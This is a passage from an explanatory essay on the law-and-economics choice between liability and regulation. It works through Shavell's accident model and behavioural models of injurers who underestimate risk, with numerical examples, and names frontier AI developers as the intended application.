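# Liability or Regulation When Injurers Underestimate Risk: The Behavioral Economics of Accident Law and Frontier AI Developers

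## How does the standard economic theory choose between liability and regulation?

Accident law determines when someone who causes harm must pay the victim. Economists study it mainly for the incentives it creates. For example, a hotel that will have to pay for injuries in a fire has a reason to install sprinklers. A government can also order every hotel to install them. Making the hotel pay after a fire is liability, and requiring sprinklers in advance is regulation. Many risky activities are subject to both. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

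The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner began the economic analysis of accidents in the early 1970s with largely informal work, and economists then put the analysis into mathematical form. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built much of what is now the standard theory, including the usual account of when a society should prefer liability to regulation. That account mostly assumes that whoever creates a risk judges it correctly.

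### The basic accident model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the simplest version of the theory, in which the injurer and the victim are strangers. The injurer's activity may cause an accident, and only the injurer can reduce the risk. The victim might be the owner of a house that a plane crashes into. Let x be the injurer's spending on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each additional unit of spending. An accident causes harm h. Everyone is risk neutral, meaning that a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 weighs as much as a certain loss of $10,000. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The level of care that does this is x*.

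Take p(x) = 1/(1+x) and h = 25, in millions of dollars if a unit helps. Without any care an accident is certain.

| Care (x) | Accident probability | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33% | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 14% | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.5 | 11.5 |

One more unit of care reduces expected harm by about 25/(1+x)². More care is worth buying until that saving falls to 1, so the optimal level, x*, is 4. The total cost is then 9, made up of 4 for care and 5 in expected harm. The chance of an accident is still one in five. Spending 9 on care would halve that chance, but the extra 5 of care would prevent only 2.5 of expected harm.

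Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost is x for care plus p(x)h in damages, the same sum that society wants to minimise. An injurer that considers only its own costs therefore chooses x*.

A negligence rule makes the injurer pay only if its care fell below a legal standard called due care. Suppose the court sets due care at 4. An injurer that spends 4 owes nothing when an accident happens, so its total cost is 4, and spending more gains it nothing. If it spends a smaller amount x, its expected total cost is x + 25/(1+x), which is never below 9, so it spends 4. Shavell credits Brown with the proof, published in 1973, that both rules lead to optimal care.

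Under the negligence rule, the injurer's cost jumps from 4 to about 9 as soon as its care drops below the standard. Because of this jump, damages can be lower than the harm and still induce due care. In the example, any damages above 6.25 are enough. Under strict liability, by contrast, any shortfall in damages lowers care.

Negligence is harder for courts to apply, though. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while one applying negligence must also determine x* and how careful the injurer was. The negligence standard therefore omits precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, whereas strict liability gives drivers a reason to take them. Negligence is nevertheless the dominant rule in practice. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) observes that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities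 that are both dangerous and uncommon. He accepts the requirement of danger but regards the restriction to uncommon activities as the fundamental error.

### Activity level

Care is how cautiously an injurer acts each time, and activity level is how much of the risky activity it does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two liability rules affect activity level differently. A driver who takes due care owes nothing under a negligence rule, so he has no reason to consider the pedestrians he may still hit when he decides how many miles to drive, and he will make even trips of little value to him. A strictly liable driver pays for those accidents, so he makes only the trips that are worth their full cost.

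In the running example, each round of the activity costs 4 in care and 5 in expected harm. Suppose the first round is worth 12 to the injurer, the second 10, the third 8, the fourth 6 and the fifth 3. Under strict liability, the injurer bears the full cost of 9 per round and stops after two rounds. Under negligence, a careful injurer bears only the 4 in care and continues through the fourth round. The two extra rounds are worth 14 to the injurer but cost society 18. Competition does not correct this problem. Careful taxi firms under a negligence rule have no accident costs to pass on, so fares are too low and passengers take too many rides.

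The excess activity grows with the harm that remains after due care, so it matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully. A court could in principle include the level of activity in the standard of care, but it would then have to decide, for example, how much a person should drive.

### Ex ante regulation and Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods by when they take effect. The state can prevent a dangerous act, for example by refusing a licence to a nuclear plant or keeping a restaurant shut until it passes inspection. It can penalise the act itself, as when it fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers even though there has been no fire. Or it can act only after harm occurs, as accident law does. Ex ante regulation means the rules that apply before any harm occurs, including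 fines for dangerous acts.

A regulator who knew p(x) and h could require care of 4 and reach the same total of 9. If the state is fully informed, every method can reach the best outcome, so the choice must depend on factors that the simple model leaves out. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will be sued, and what the system costs to run.

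The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. The state will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving a live wire exposed if it cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on it, so it does better to wait and make the person responsible pay for any injuries. But the threat of damages will not make people careful with an insecticide if they don't know it causes cancer. If the state does know, a ban may be the better tool.

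*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalizes this argument. Each injurer knows how much harm it would cause, while the regulator knows only how harm is distributed across injurers and has to set one standard for all. The best uniform standard is the level of care that would be optimal for an injurer who would cause the average harm. With the same p(x) as before, if half the firms would cause harm of 1 and half would cause harm of 49, the average is still 25. The regulator therefore requires care of 4 from everyone, at an average total cost of 9. Under strict liability, the safe firms spend nothing on care and the dangerous ones spend 6, and the average total cost is 7. Liability has the lower cost because the uniform standard makes safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little.

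**Ability to pay.** A court cannot collect more than the injurer owns. An injurer that cannot pay full damages, which economists call judgment-proof, therefore ignores part of the harm when it decides how much care to take. If the injurer in the running example has assets of 9 and could cause harm of 25, then under strict liability it minimises x + 9/(1+x), assuming for simplicity that spending on care does not reduce those assets. It spends 2 on care instead of 4, and the total cost to society rises from 9 to 10.3. A negligence rule is less sensitive to limited assets. Under that rule, the same injurer still takes due care of 4, because being negligent would cost it at least 5. It would take less than due care only if its assets were below 6.25.

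Regulation avoids the problem of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause, because a firm must meet the standard to operate. In the earlier example of a mixed group of safe and dangerous firms, if each firm has assets of 16, the average cost is 8.1 under strict liability and 9 under the uniform standard. If each has assets of 9, the average cost under strict liability rises to 9.7, and the uniform standard does better. Fines for dangerous acts can also deter injurers who are too poor for damages to deter. In an example from Shavell's 2003 chapter, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The prospect of damages deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, but a fine of 100 that he is certain to face deters him if he has at least 50. The problem of limited assets also affects large companies, which can cause more harm than their assets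 would cover.

**The chance of a lawsuit.** An injurer that expects victims to sue only some of the time discounts the damages it might owe. In the running example, a 36 percent chance of suit cuts care under strict liability from 4 to 2, the same reduction as when the injurer has assets of only 9. Victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source (a lung cancer might come from the workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither), because the harm appears decades later, or because it is spread across so many victims that no single one finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

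Shavell's 1983 paper combines knowledge, assets and the chance of suit in a numerical example. The harm a firm would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability does better than this standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of suit, and also when they have $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance. Regulation does better when they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance.

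The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on administrative cost. Several estimates cited in Shavell's 2005 survey suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it incurs these costs only when harm occurs, whereas regulators have to inspect safe and unsafe parties alike. In a stylised model, Shavell (2012) finds that a negligence rule therefore inherently costs less to enforce than regulation. Regulation can cost less when many people suffer the same harm. For example, an inspector can check the height of a smokestack at little cost, while millions of lawsuits over its smoke would be very expensive.

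Shavell thinks actual law roughly follows these four considerations. Liability governs accidents such as a tree I cut down landing on my neighbour's garage. I knew more about the tree than any agency could, I can probably pay, and my neighbour knows whom to sue. States heavily regulate nuclear plants, dams and drugs, which can cause losses larger than any owner could pay and whose risks often take technical expertise to judge. Shavell offers this account tentatively and grants that interest groups also shape the law. He also finds that using liability and regulation together is often better than using either alone.

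### Better information and unbiased judgement

In the 1983 model, if injurers can pay in full for the harm they cause and are always sued for it, liability alone is best and the optimal regulatory standard is zero. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe the standard position similarly, writing that a benevolent government would seldom regulate where courts enforce contracts and decide accident claims.

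This result depends on what the injurer knows. In Shavell's basic model, injurers have perfect knowledge of the risks they create, so they should decide how much care to take. This premise comes from the assumptions economists generally make about decision makers. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) assumes that actors look ahead and maximise their expected utility, and the textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* calls it a central assumption of economics that decision makers can calculate the costs and benefits of their alternatives.

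Shavell did relax the assumption of accurate risk perception for victims. His 1980 article considers restaurant customers who underestimate the risk of food poisoning, while the restaurants judge it correctly. The customers buy too many meals under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, because the restaurant then compensates them and the price of a meal already includes the cost of the risk.

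In an extension of the 1983 model, injurers sometimes underestimate risk. The harm from an accident has two parts. Each injurer knows the part that depends on its own circumstances. Only the regulator knows the other part, which is the same for all injurers, so injurers assume it equals its average value. In Shavell's example, the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, so every injurer assumes $10,000. When it is actually $20,000, injurers take too little care, and adding a regulatory standard to liability improves the outcome. When it is $0, they take more care than they need to. Injurers know the odds and apply them correctly, so their errors average out to zero.

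The statement that an injurer knows its risk therefore combines two claims. The first is that the firm has information the regulator lacks, because it has seen test results and near misses that the regulator has not. The second is that the firm judges its information without bias, so its estimate of the risk is right on average. Either claim can be true without the other. The injurers in Shavell's extension lack information but judge without bias. A firm could also have every relevant record, all together indicating a one-in-five chance of an accident, and still believe the chance is one in ten.

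The right remedy depends on whether an injurer lacks information or misreads it. Shavell points out that a state with superior information can sometimes share it instead of regulating in advance. A regulator has no such information to give a firm that already holds better records but interprets them too optimistically. Shavell's first determinant is how much each side knows, and here the firm knows more. But the firm chooses its level of care based on its own estimate of the risk, and a regulator with poorer records and no such bias may have a more accurate estimate, even when the firm can pay damages and is certain to be sued.

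## Does an optimistic injurer take too little care under strict liability?

A strictly liable injurer weighs the cost of each precaution against the damages it expects to avoid. If it thinks accidents are rarer than they are, it seems bound to spend too little. Much of the literature on optimism starts from this view. Parisi and Luppi (2009) argue in *Beyond Liability* that people think risks are less likely to befall them than others, and so take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics. Luppi and Parisi (2016) likewise write in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* that optimism leads people to take suboptimal precautions.

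Results differ across the formal models. In some, an optimistic injurer takes the right amount of care, and in one it can take too much.

Under strict liability, an injurer spends on care until another dollar of care would reduce its expected damages by only a dollar. It estimates that reduction from how much it thinks the extra care would lower the accident probability, which is the slope of its perceived curve of accident probability against care. How high it thinks the probability is doesn't affect its choice.

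*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni 2024) gives the two kinds of error separate names. An injurer is "risk-optimistic" if it assigns a lower probability to an accident than the victim does at every level of care, and "precaution-optimistic" if it believes that extra care lowers the probability by more than the victim believes. Franzoni treats both parties' beliefs as reasonable, but the definitions also work with the true probability in place of the victim's estimate. An injurer can be optimistic about the risk and pessimistic about precautions at once, and this is the combination that reduces care.

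### Understating the risk by a constant factor

In the simplest model, the injurer underestimates the probability of an accident by the same proportion at every level of care. If the true probability at care level x is p(x), the injurer believes it is k·p(x), where k is the belief ratio. When k is 0.5, the injurer always thinks accidents are half as likely as they are.

In the running example, p(x) = 1/(1+x) and the harm h is 25. An injurer with accurate beliefs spends 4 on care. An optimistic one minimises x + 25k/(1+x), its spending on care plus the damages it expects. It expects one more unit of care to save about 25k/(1+x)², so it stops adding care when that saving falls to 1. Its level of care is therefore √(25k) − 1, or √(kh) − 1 for any harm h.

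| Belief ratio (k) | Care chosen | Probability believed | True probability | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 9 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 16% | 25% | 9.25 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 12% | 33% | 10.3 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 8% | 50% | 13.5 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 4% | 100% | 25 |

Here, as is usually claimed, an optimistic injurer takes too little care under strict liability. Care falls as optimism grows for any p(x) with diminishing returns to care, because multiplying the curve by a fraction makes it flatter as well as lower. The injurer therefore underestimates both the risk and how much care reduces it, in the same proportion. In Franzoni's terms, the injurer is risk-optimistic and precaution-pessimistic.

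As the injurer underestimates the risk more, total cost rises slowly at first. An injurer that misses more than a third of the risk (k = 0.64) adds less than 3 percent to total cost, because the care it omits would have reduced expected harm by only slightly more than it cost. At k = 0.16, total cost is 50 percent higher than it should be, and at k = 0.04 the injurer takes no care.

The belief ratio affects the injurer's choice of care in the same way as the chance of a lawsuit. An injurer that believes the risk is 36 percent of its true level spends 2 on care, as much as an accurate injurer in Shavell's framework that faces a 36 percent chance of suit. It is therefore impossible to tell from the level of care alone whether an injurer underestimates the risk or faces a low chance of suit.

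### Understating every probability by the same amount

Suppose instead that the injurer subtracts a fixed amount from the true probability. If the amount is 10 percentage points, it believes the chance of an accident is 10 percent when it is really 20 percent, and 23 percent when it is really 33 percent. Its perceived probability curve is lower than the true one but has the same slope. It minimises x + 25/(1+x) − 2.5, and the constant 2.5 doesn't change where the minimum lies, so it spends 4 on care, the optimal amount. Franzoni draws this as the first of three patterns of disagreement, in which the parties agree on how much precautions reduce the risk and disagree only about its size.

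A belief like this can arise when a firm overlooks a source of accidents that its precautions don't affect. Suppose a hotel correctly estimates how far the chance of an electrical fire falls with safer wiring, but forgets about lightning. It underestimates the total risk of fire but still has enough incentive to install the right wiring.

Two injurers can therefore give the same wrong estimate and behave differently. If one subtracts 10 percentage points from every probability and the other halves every probability, both would estimate a 10 percent risk at a care level of 4. But the first spends 4 on care, while the second spends about 2.5. We can tell from their answers that both are optimistic, but to predict their care we would also have to ask how much they think more care would reduce the risk.

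The result has a limit because no one can believe in a probability below zero. An injurer that subtracts 25 points thinks the risk is zero once the true probability has fallen to 25 percent, so it stops at a care level of 3. In the running example, subtracting points leaves care unchanged unless the injurer subtracts more than 20, in which case it takes too little care.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

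Eric Posner's *Probability Errors* (2003) analyses a different kind of optimism. His optimistic injurer judges large probabilities correctly but treats any probability below some cutoff as zero. This assumption has some support from experiments on choice under risk, which find that people often give small probabilities too much weight but may ignore very small ones.

Suppose an injurer who spends x on care has an accident with probability 1/x², and the harm from an accident is 4. Here x must be at least 1, since a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The total cost is x + 4/x², which is lowest at x = 2. At that level, the injurer spends 2 on care, the accident probability is one in four and expected harm is 1, for a total of 3.

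Now suppose the injurer treats any probability at or below a cutoff t as zero. Once its care reaches 1/√t, the true probability has fallen to t, so the injurer thinks it has eliminated the risk and counts only the cost of care. It therefore compares two options. It can spend 2 on care, accept a risk that it still sees, and expect a total cost of 3, or it can spend 1/√t and expect to pay nothing more.

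| Cutoff | Care at which the risk seems to vanish | Care chosen | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 16% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.14 |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 44% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.28 |

If the cutoff is below 1/9, making the risk seem to vanish would take more than 3 units of care. The injurer doesn't think that is worth the money, so it stays at 2 and its optimism has no effect. If the cutoff is between 1/9 and 1/4, the injurer can make the risk seem to vanish by spending between 2 and 3, which is less than the total of 3 it would otherwise expect to pay, so it takes too much care. The injurer takes too little care only if the cutoff is above 1/4, because the risk then seems to vanish before care reaches 2.

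An optimistic injurer can take excessive care for the same reason that a negligence rule gives injurers a strong incentive to reach due care. An injurer with a cutoff thinks it can escape all risk by spending a little more to reach that cutoff, so it greatly overvalues the last step. As optimism increases, care rises before it falls. It jumps from the optimum of 2 to almost 3 as the cutoff passes 1/9, declines back to 2 at a cutoff of 1/4, and then drops below the optimum.

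The injurer in the running example follows the same pattern. It spends the optimal 4 if the cutoff is below 10 percent, more than 4 if the cutoff is between 10 and 20 percent, and less than 4 if the cutoff is above 20 percent.

A cutoff is harm-sensitive if it depends on the size of the harm and harm-insensitive if it doesn't. The difference is large when accidents are severe. If the accident probability stays at 1/x² and the harm rises from 4 to 108, the optimal level of care rises from 2 to 6, and the lowest total cost is 9. An injurer with a fixed cutoff of one in four still spends only 2, because it considers only the probability, and the true total cost is then 29. Another injurer might ignore an accident only when the expected harm is below 1. Its cutoff is also one in four at a harm of 4, but it drops to 1 in 108 at a harm of 108. Reaching that cutoff would take more than 10 units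 of care, which exceeds the lowest total cost of 9, so this injurer spends the optimal 6.

So a harm-insensitive injurer takes about the right care, or too much, when accidents are minor, and far too little when they are severe. In the proportional model, whose formula is √(kh) − 1, an optimistic injurer always takes too little care, though still more when the harm is larger.

Franzoni describes a similar belief about toxic substances, which scientists often assume have a safe dose. The injurer and the victim both accept that enough precaution removes the danger, but the injurer thinks less is needed. If the injurer is wrong, it stops at a level of care that still leaves some risk.

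### Lacking confidence in any single estimate

The injurers discussed so far hold wrong beliefs with full confidence. But a new technology may have no reliable accident record, and an injurer may doubt every estimate it has. Economists call this ambiguity. Eide's *Accident Liability with Rank Dependence* places ambiguity between ignorance, where a person can't rule out any probability distribution, and ordinary risk, where he has ruled out all but one. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016) point out in *Ambiguity and Accident Law* that environmental accidents often have ambiguous risks.

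*A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007) adds ambiguity to the basic accident model by representing the injurer's beliefs with a neoadditive capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but the weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. This lets the model represent an injurer's lack of confidence in a probability estimate. A neoadditive capacity starts from an ordinary probability estimate and adjusts it towards the best and worst possible outcomes.

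The adjustment has two parameters. The first, δ (delta), is the degree of ambiguity. At δ = 0 the injurer trusts its estimate completely, and at δ = 1 it disregards it. The second, α (alpha), is the degree of optimism, which is the share of the remaining weight that the injurer puts on the best outcome. The rest goes on the worst. For any event A that is neither impossible nor certain, with estimated probability P(A), the capacity is

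ν(A) = (1 − δ)·P(A) + δα.

In the accident model the best outcome is no accident and the worst is an accident. Using the formula for the event "no accident", and giving the accident whatever weight is left over, the injurer acts as if the probability of an accident were

(1 − δ)·p(x) + δ(1 − α).

For example, suppose the estimate is 25 percent and δ is 0.36. A complete optimist (α = 1) acts as if the probability were 16 percent, and a complete pessimist (α = 0) as if it were 52 percent.

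Under strict liability with a fixed harm, the second term of this expression doesn't change with care, so it raises or lowers the injurer's curve without altering its slope, just as a fixed subtraction does. The first term multiplies the true curve by 1 − δ, which makes it flatter. The injurer therefore takes the same care as one with a belief ratio of 1 − δ. In the running example, that level of care is √(25(1 − δ)) − 1, which doesn't depend on α.

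| Ambiguity (δ) | Optimism (α) | Care chosen | True probability | Probability acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.36 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.36 | 0.75 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.36 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 52% |

The optimist and the pessimist both spend 3 on care, which is too little. The injurer in the third row also spends too little, even though he acts on exactly the right probability. All three distrust the estimate of what one more precaution is worth. The optimist thinks the accident probably won't happen anyway, while the pessimist fears that it will happen whatever he does.

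Optimism does affect care when precautions also limit the damage. Safer wiring makes a hotel fire less likely, while sprinklers make it less destructive. A pessimist puts extra weight on the worst outcome, so he will pay more for sprinklers than an optimist, who gives that outcome little attention.

Suppose the probability of an accident is still 1/(1+x), but the harm also falls with care. It equals 62.5/(1+x), so it drops from 62.5 with no care to 12.5 at a care level of 4. The optimal level of care is again 4. With δ at 0.5, a complete optimist spends about 3.0 on care and a complete pessimist about 5.4. If α is above 0.6, any ambiguity makes the injurer take too little care, and more ambiguity increases the shortfall. If α is below 0.6, ambiguity leads to too much care.

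This agrees with Teitelbaum's general finding that ambiguity lowers care if the injurer is optimistic and raises it if he is pessimistic, and that care falls as optimism rises. Teitelbaum concludes that strict liability isn't generally efficient under ambiguity, and suggests that negligence may perform better. His finding supports the usual claim about optimists, but optimism itself affects care through the size of the harm. Where precautions only make accidents less frequent, the lack of confidence lowers care and optimism has no further effect.

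### Knowing the probability but weighting it wrongly

An injurer can also know the correct probability but give it the wrong weight in its decision. Psychologists have often found this in experiments, and two papers from 2007 apply the finding to accident law.

Eide replaces the accident probability p with a weight q(p) and keeps the rest of the basic model. The injurer then takes too much care if the slope of q is above 1 at the accident probability it chooses, and too little if the slope is below 1. A slope above 1 means that the injurer perceives a one-percentage-point fall in the true probability as a larger fall. Eide suggests that strict liability will tend to produce too much care, since people usually overweight small probabilities of bad outcomes.

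That last step is doubtful, because it infers the slope of the curve from its height. Jochen Bigus's *Wie sollte das Deliktsrecht bei beschränkt rationalem Verhalten des Schädigers ausgestaltet sein?* (How should tort law be designed when injurers have bounded rationality?) gives a counterexample in which an auditor is looking for an error in a company's accounts. Each hour of work costs €200, and missing the error causes a loss of €1 million. After 500 hours the chance of missing it is 9 percent, and after 600 hours it is 6.5 percent. The extra 100 hours cost €20,000 and save €25,000 in expected losses, so the auditor should work them. The next 100 hours would save only €15,000, so 600 hours is the optimum.

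An injurer who overestimates the risk can still take too little care if he underestimates how much care reduces it. Bigus's auditor treats a 9 percent probability as 10.4 percent and a 6.5 percent probability as 8.5 percent, so the extra 100 hours seem to reduce the risk by 1.9 points instead of 2.5. He values that reduction at €19,000, which is less than the extra hours cost, and he stops at 500 hours.

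The two results are consistent because they concern different parts of the weighting curve. In Eide's numerical example, a probability of 20 percent gets a weight of 30 percent, and a probability of 80 percent gets 60 percent. The weight therefore rises on average one and a half times as fast as the probability between 0 and 20 percent, but only half as fast between 20 and 80 percent. An injurer who weights probabilities this way would overvalue care that brings a small risk close to zero and undervalue care that turns a large risk into a moderate one. Where the steep part ends is an empirical question, and in Bigus's table the curve is already flat at 9 percent.

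Bigus also considers loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the auditor counts damages as losses that weigh two and a half times as much as his working time, he works 800 hours instead of 600. If he also counts his working time as a loss, the effect cancels out and he works 600. Bigus knows of no empirical study that shows which version is more realistic. He doesn't combine the two biases, but his figures imply that an auditor who weights probabilities wrongly and feels only damages as losses would consider either 700 or 800 hours best. A second bias can therefore more than offset the first, so we can't tell how much care injurers take just from knowing that they underestimate what care achieves.

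### How much of the activity an optimist undertakes

Strict liability is also meant to limit how often injurers engage in the activity, and that decision depends on the height of the curve. An injurer goes ahead if the activity is worth more to it than the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay, so an injurer that expects too few accidents will go ahead too often.

In the earlier example, the injurer's five rounds of activity are worth 12, 10, 8, 6 and 3. Under strict liability, an injurer with accurate beliefs stops after two rounds, for a net gain of 4, while optimistic injurers continue for longer.

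| Injurer's belief | Care | Believed cost per round | True cost per round | Rounds | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 points too low | 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 0.64 | 3 | 7 | 9.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| k = 0.16 | 1 | 3 | 13.5 | 4 | −18 |

The injurer that understates every probability by 10 points still takes the right amount of care, but its mistake leads it to add a third round, which is worth 8 and costs society 9. The injurer with k = 0.16 spends too little on care, which makes every round more dangerous, and also runs twice as many rounds as it should. (It would expect a fifth round just to break even.) Each of its rounds costs society 13.5, which is more than even the first is worth, so society would be better off if this injurer ran no rounds.

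The threshold model leads to the same conclusion if the injurer is optimistic enough. In the example with a harm of 4, an injurer with a cutoff below 1/9 still expects the full cost of 3, so it chooses the right level of activity. One with a cutoff of 16 percent spends 2.5 on care and expects no accidents, although the true cost is 3.14. It takes too much care each time and does the activity too often. Mild optimism can be harmless in the proportional model too. At k = 0.9, the injurer expects each round to cost about 8.5, so it still turns down the third round, which is worth 8.

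Under a negligence rule, an injurer that takes due care runs four rounds whatever it believes about the risk. An injurer optimistic enough to skip due care does so because skipping it looks even cheaper, so it won't run fewer rounds. Optimism does shrink the advantage of strict liability. With accurate beliefs, strict liability cuts activity from four rounds to two. At k = 0.64 it cuts activity only to three rounds, and at k = 0.16 it doesn't cut activity at all.

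Pessimism under ambiguity instead reduces activity. The complete pessimist with δ = 0.36 spends 3 on care and acts as if the chance of an accident were 52 percent. He therefore thinks a round costs 16 and does none, although the first round is worth 12 and would actually cost 9.25. If he had to carry out the activity anyway, he would take too little care.

The claim that liability under-deters optimists therefore requires different assumptions for care and for activity. If the injurer believes the accident probability is lower than it really is at every level of care, it will always expect a total cost below the true minimum, whatever the shape of its curve. If that gap is large enough to change a decision, the injurer will do too much of the activity. To take too little care, the injurer must also underestimate how much a further precaution would reduce expected harm. This happens when its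 belief is too low by a constant factor, or when a cutoff is high enough to make it feel safe before it reaches optimal care. It does not happen when the injurer understates every probability by the same modest amount.

Parisi and Luppi start from evidence that people rate their own risk below average. This evidence concerns the height of the curve, or how large injurers think their risk is, so it directly supports the prediction of too much activity. Predicting too little care also requires knowing how much the injurer thinks its next precaution would reduce the risk. A firm that has studied its precautions closely but missed some source of danger may be optimistic and still take enough care. But a firm that discounts all its risk estimates by the same proportion, because it thinks it is better run than its competitors, will also take too little care.

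## Does a negligence rule hold up better than strict liability?

Under strict liability, an injurer has to judge what each further precaution is worth, whereas under a negligence rule it mainly has to decide whether to meet the standard of due care. Meeting the standard removes all liability at once, so doing so is worthwhile even for an injurer that underestimates how often accidents happen.

In the running example, due care costs 4. An injurer that takes less than due care does best to spend √(25k) − 1 on care, as it would under strict liability. It expects a total cost of 2√(25k) − 1, or 10√k − 1. It complies if that total is at least 4, which means k is at least 1/4.

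| Belief ratio (k) | Believed cost of falling short | Care under negligence | Care under strict liability | True total cost, negligence | True total cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9.25 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Under negligence, an injurer that misses almost three quarters of the risk still takes optimal care. Once k falls just below 1/4, its care drops from 4 to 1.5, and at that point and below, negligence and strict liability produce the same result.

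The limit is the same for all harms of 4 or more, and lower for smaller harms. For a harm h of at least 4, due care costs √h − 1, and the injurer believes falling short would cost 2√(kh) − 1. Both costs rise with the square root of h, so h cancels out when they are compared, and due care costs no more than the believed cost of falling short whenever √k is at least 1/2.

The limit depends on how well precautions work. With an accident probability of 1/x² instead of 1/(1+x), the limit is 8/27, or about 0.30. An injurer that complies with a negligence rule escapes liability for the accidents that happen despite due care, so the rule gives the strongest incentive where many such accidents remain. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and cuts the chance of a harm of 25 from 40 to 20 percent. Under strict liability, the injurer expects the precaution to save 5k and takes it only if k is at least 0.8. Under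 negligence, the precaution also frees the injurer from liability for the remaining 20 percent, so the injurer expects to save 10k and takes the precaution if k is at least 0.4. But if the precaution cuts the chance from 20 percent to zero, no risk remains, and k must be at least 0.8 under both rules.

### Other kinds of optimism, and the activity level

If an injurer subtracts a fixed number of points from every probability, the largest subtraction at which it still takes due care is the same under both rules, 20 points in the running example. Negligence can work better than strict liability for Posner's injurer, who treats small probabilities as zero. With a harm of 4 and due care of 2, an injurer with a cutoff of 16 percent spends 2.5 under strict liability, because the risk then seems to be zero. Under negligence it spends only 2, because that is enough to escape liability. An injurer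 with a cutoff of 44 percent spends 1.5 under either rule, less than due care, because the risk already seems to be zero.

Teitelbaum models injurers who lack confidence in their estimates and proves that only those who are optimistic and face high ambiguity fail to comply with a standard set at optimal care. Teitelbaum's numerical table and the running example show the same pattern. In the running example, a complete optimist (α = 1) obeys the standard of 4 until the degree of ambiguity, δ, passes 0.75. At α = 0.9, he obeys it until δ passes about 0.93. If α is 0.84 or lower, he obeys it at any δ, because he gives the possibility of an accident enough weight to want to be free of liability. Under strict liability, though, any ambiguity reduced his care. Negligence also keeps pessimists from taking excessive care, because they have no reason to spend more than the standard requires.

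This advantage applies only to care. In the five-round example, a compliant injurer still runs four rounds, whose value of 36 only just covers their true cost. Strict liability does better when optimism is mild, with a net gain of 2.25 at k = 0.64. At k = 0.36, a strictly liable injurer also runs four rounds but takes too little care, for a net loss of about 5.3, so negligence is better. The ranking changes near k = 0.5. When k is below 1/4, the injurer violates the negligence standard and the two rules are equally bad. Franzoni ranks strict liability first for injurers who are optimistic about the risk, but with damages set above the harm.

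### Paying only for the harm that negligence caused

The jump in liability at due care assumes that a negligent injurer pays for every accident, but courts generally also require the plaintiff to prove that the negligence caused the harm. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, gives an example from Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*. A stadium owner should build a 10-foot fence but builds a 9-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball flies over at 9½ feet and hits someone, but not if it flies over at 12 feet, because a 10-foot fence wouldn't have stopped it.

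An owner whose fence is an inch too low is therefore liable for very few balls. Liability rises gradually from zero as care falls below the standard, rather than jumping. Ben-Shahar credits Mark Grady and Kahan with showing this, and notes that most economic models, including part of Shavell's 1987 book, had assumed a jump. The assumption was harmless in models with perfect information, because injurers in those models take due care with or without the jump.

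Limiting damages to the accidents that negligence causes matters a great deal when injurers are optimistic. In the running example, an injurer that spends 3 on care has an accident 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent at due care. Its negligence therefore causes one in five of its accidents, and its true expected damages are 1.25 instead of 6.25. An injurer with accurate beliefs still complies, because due care costs 4 and falling short costs 4.25. At k = 0.64, the injurer expects damages of only 0.8, so falling short seems to cost 3.8 and it spends 3. In general, it minimises x + k(25/(1+x) − 5) by choosing care of √(25k) − 1. Any k below 1 reduces care by exactly as much as under strict liability.

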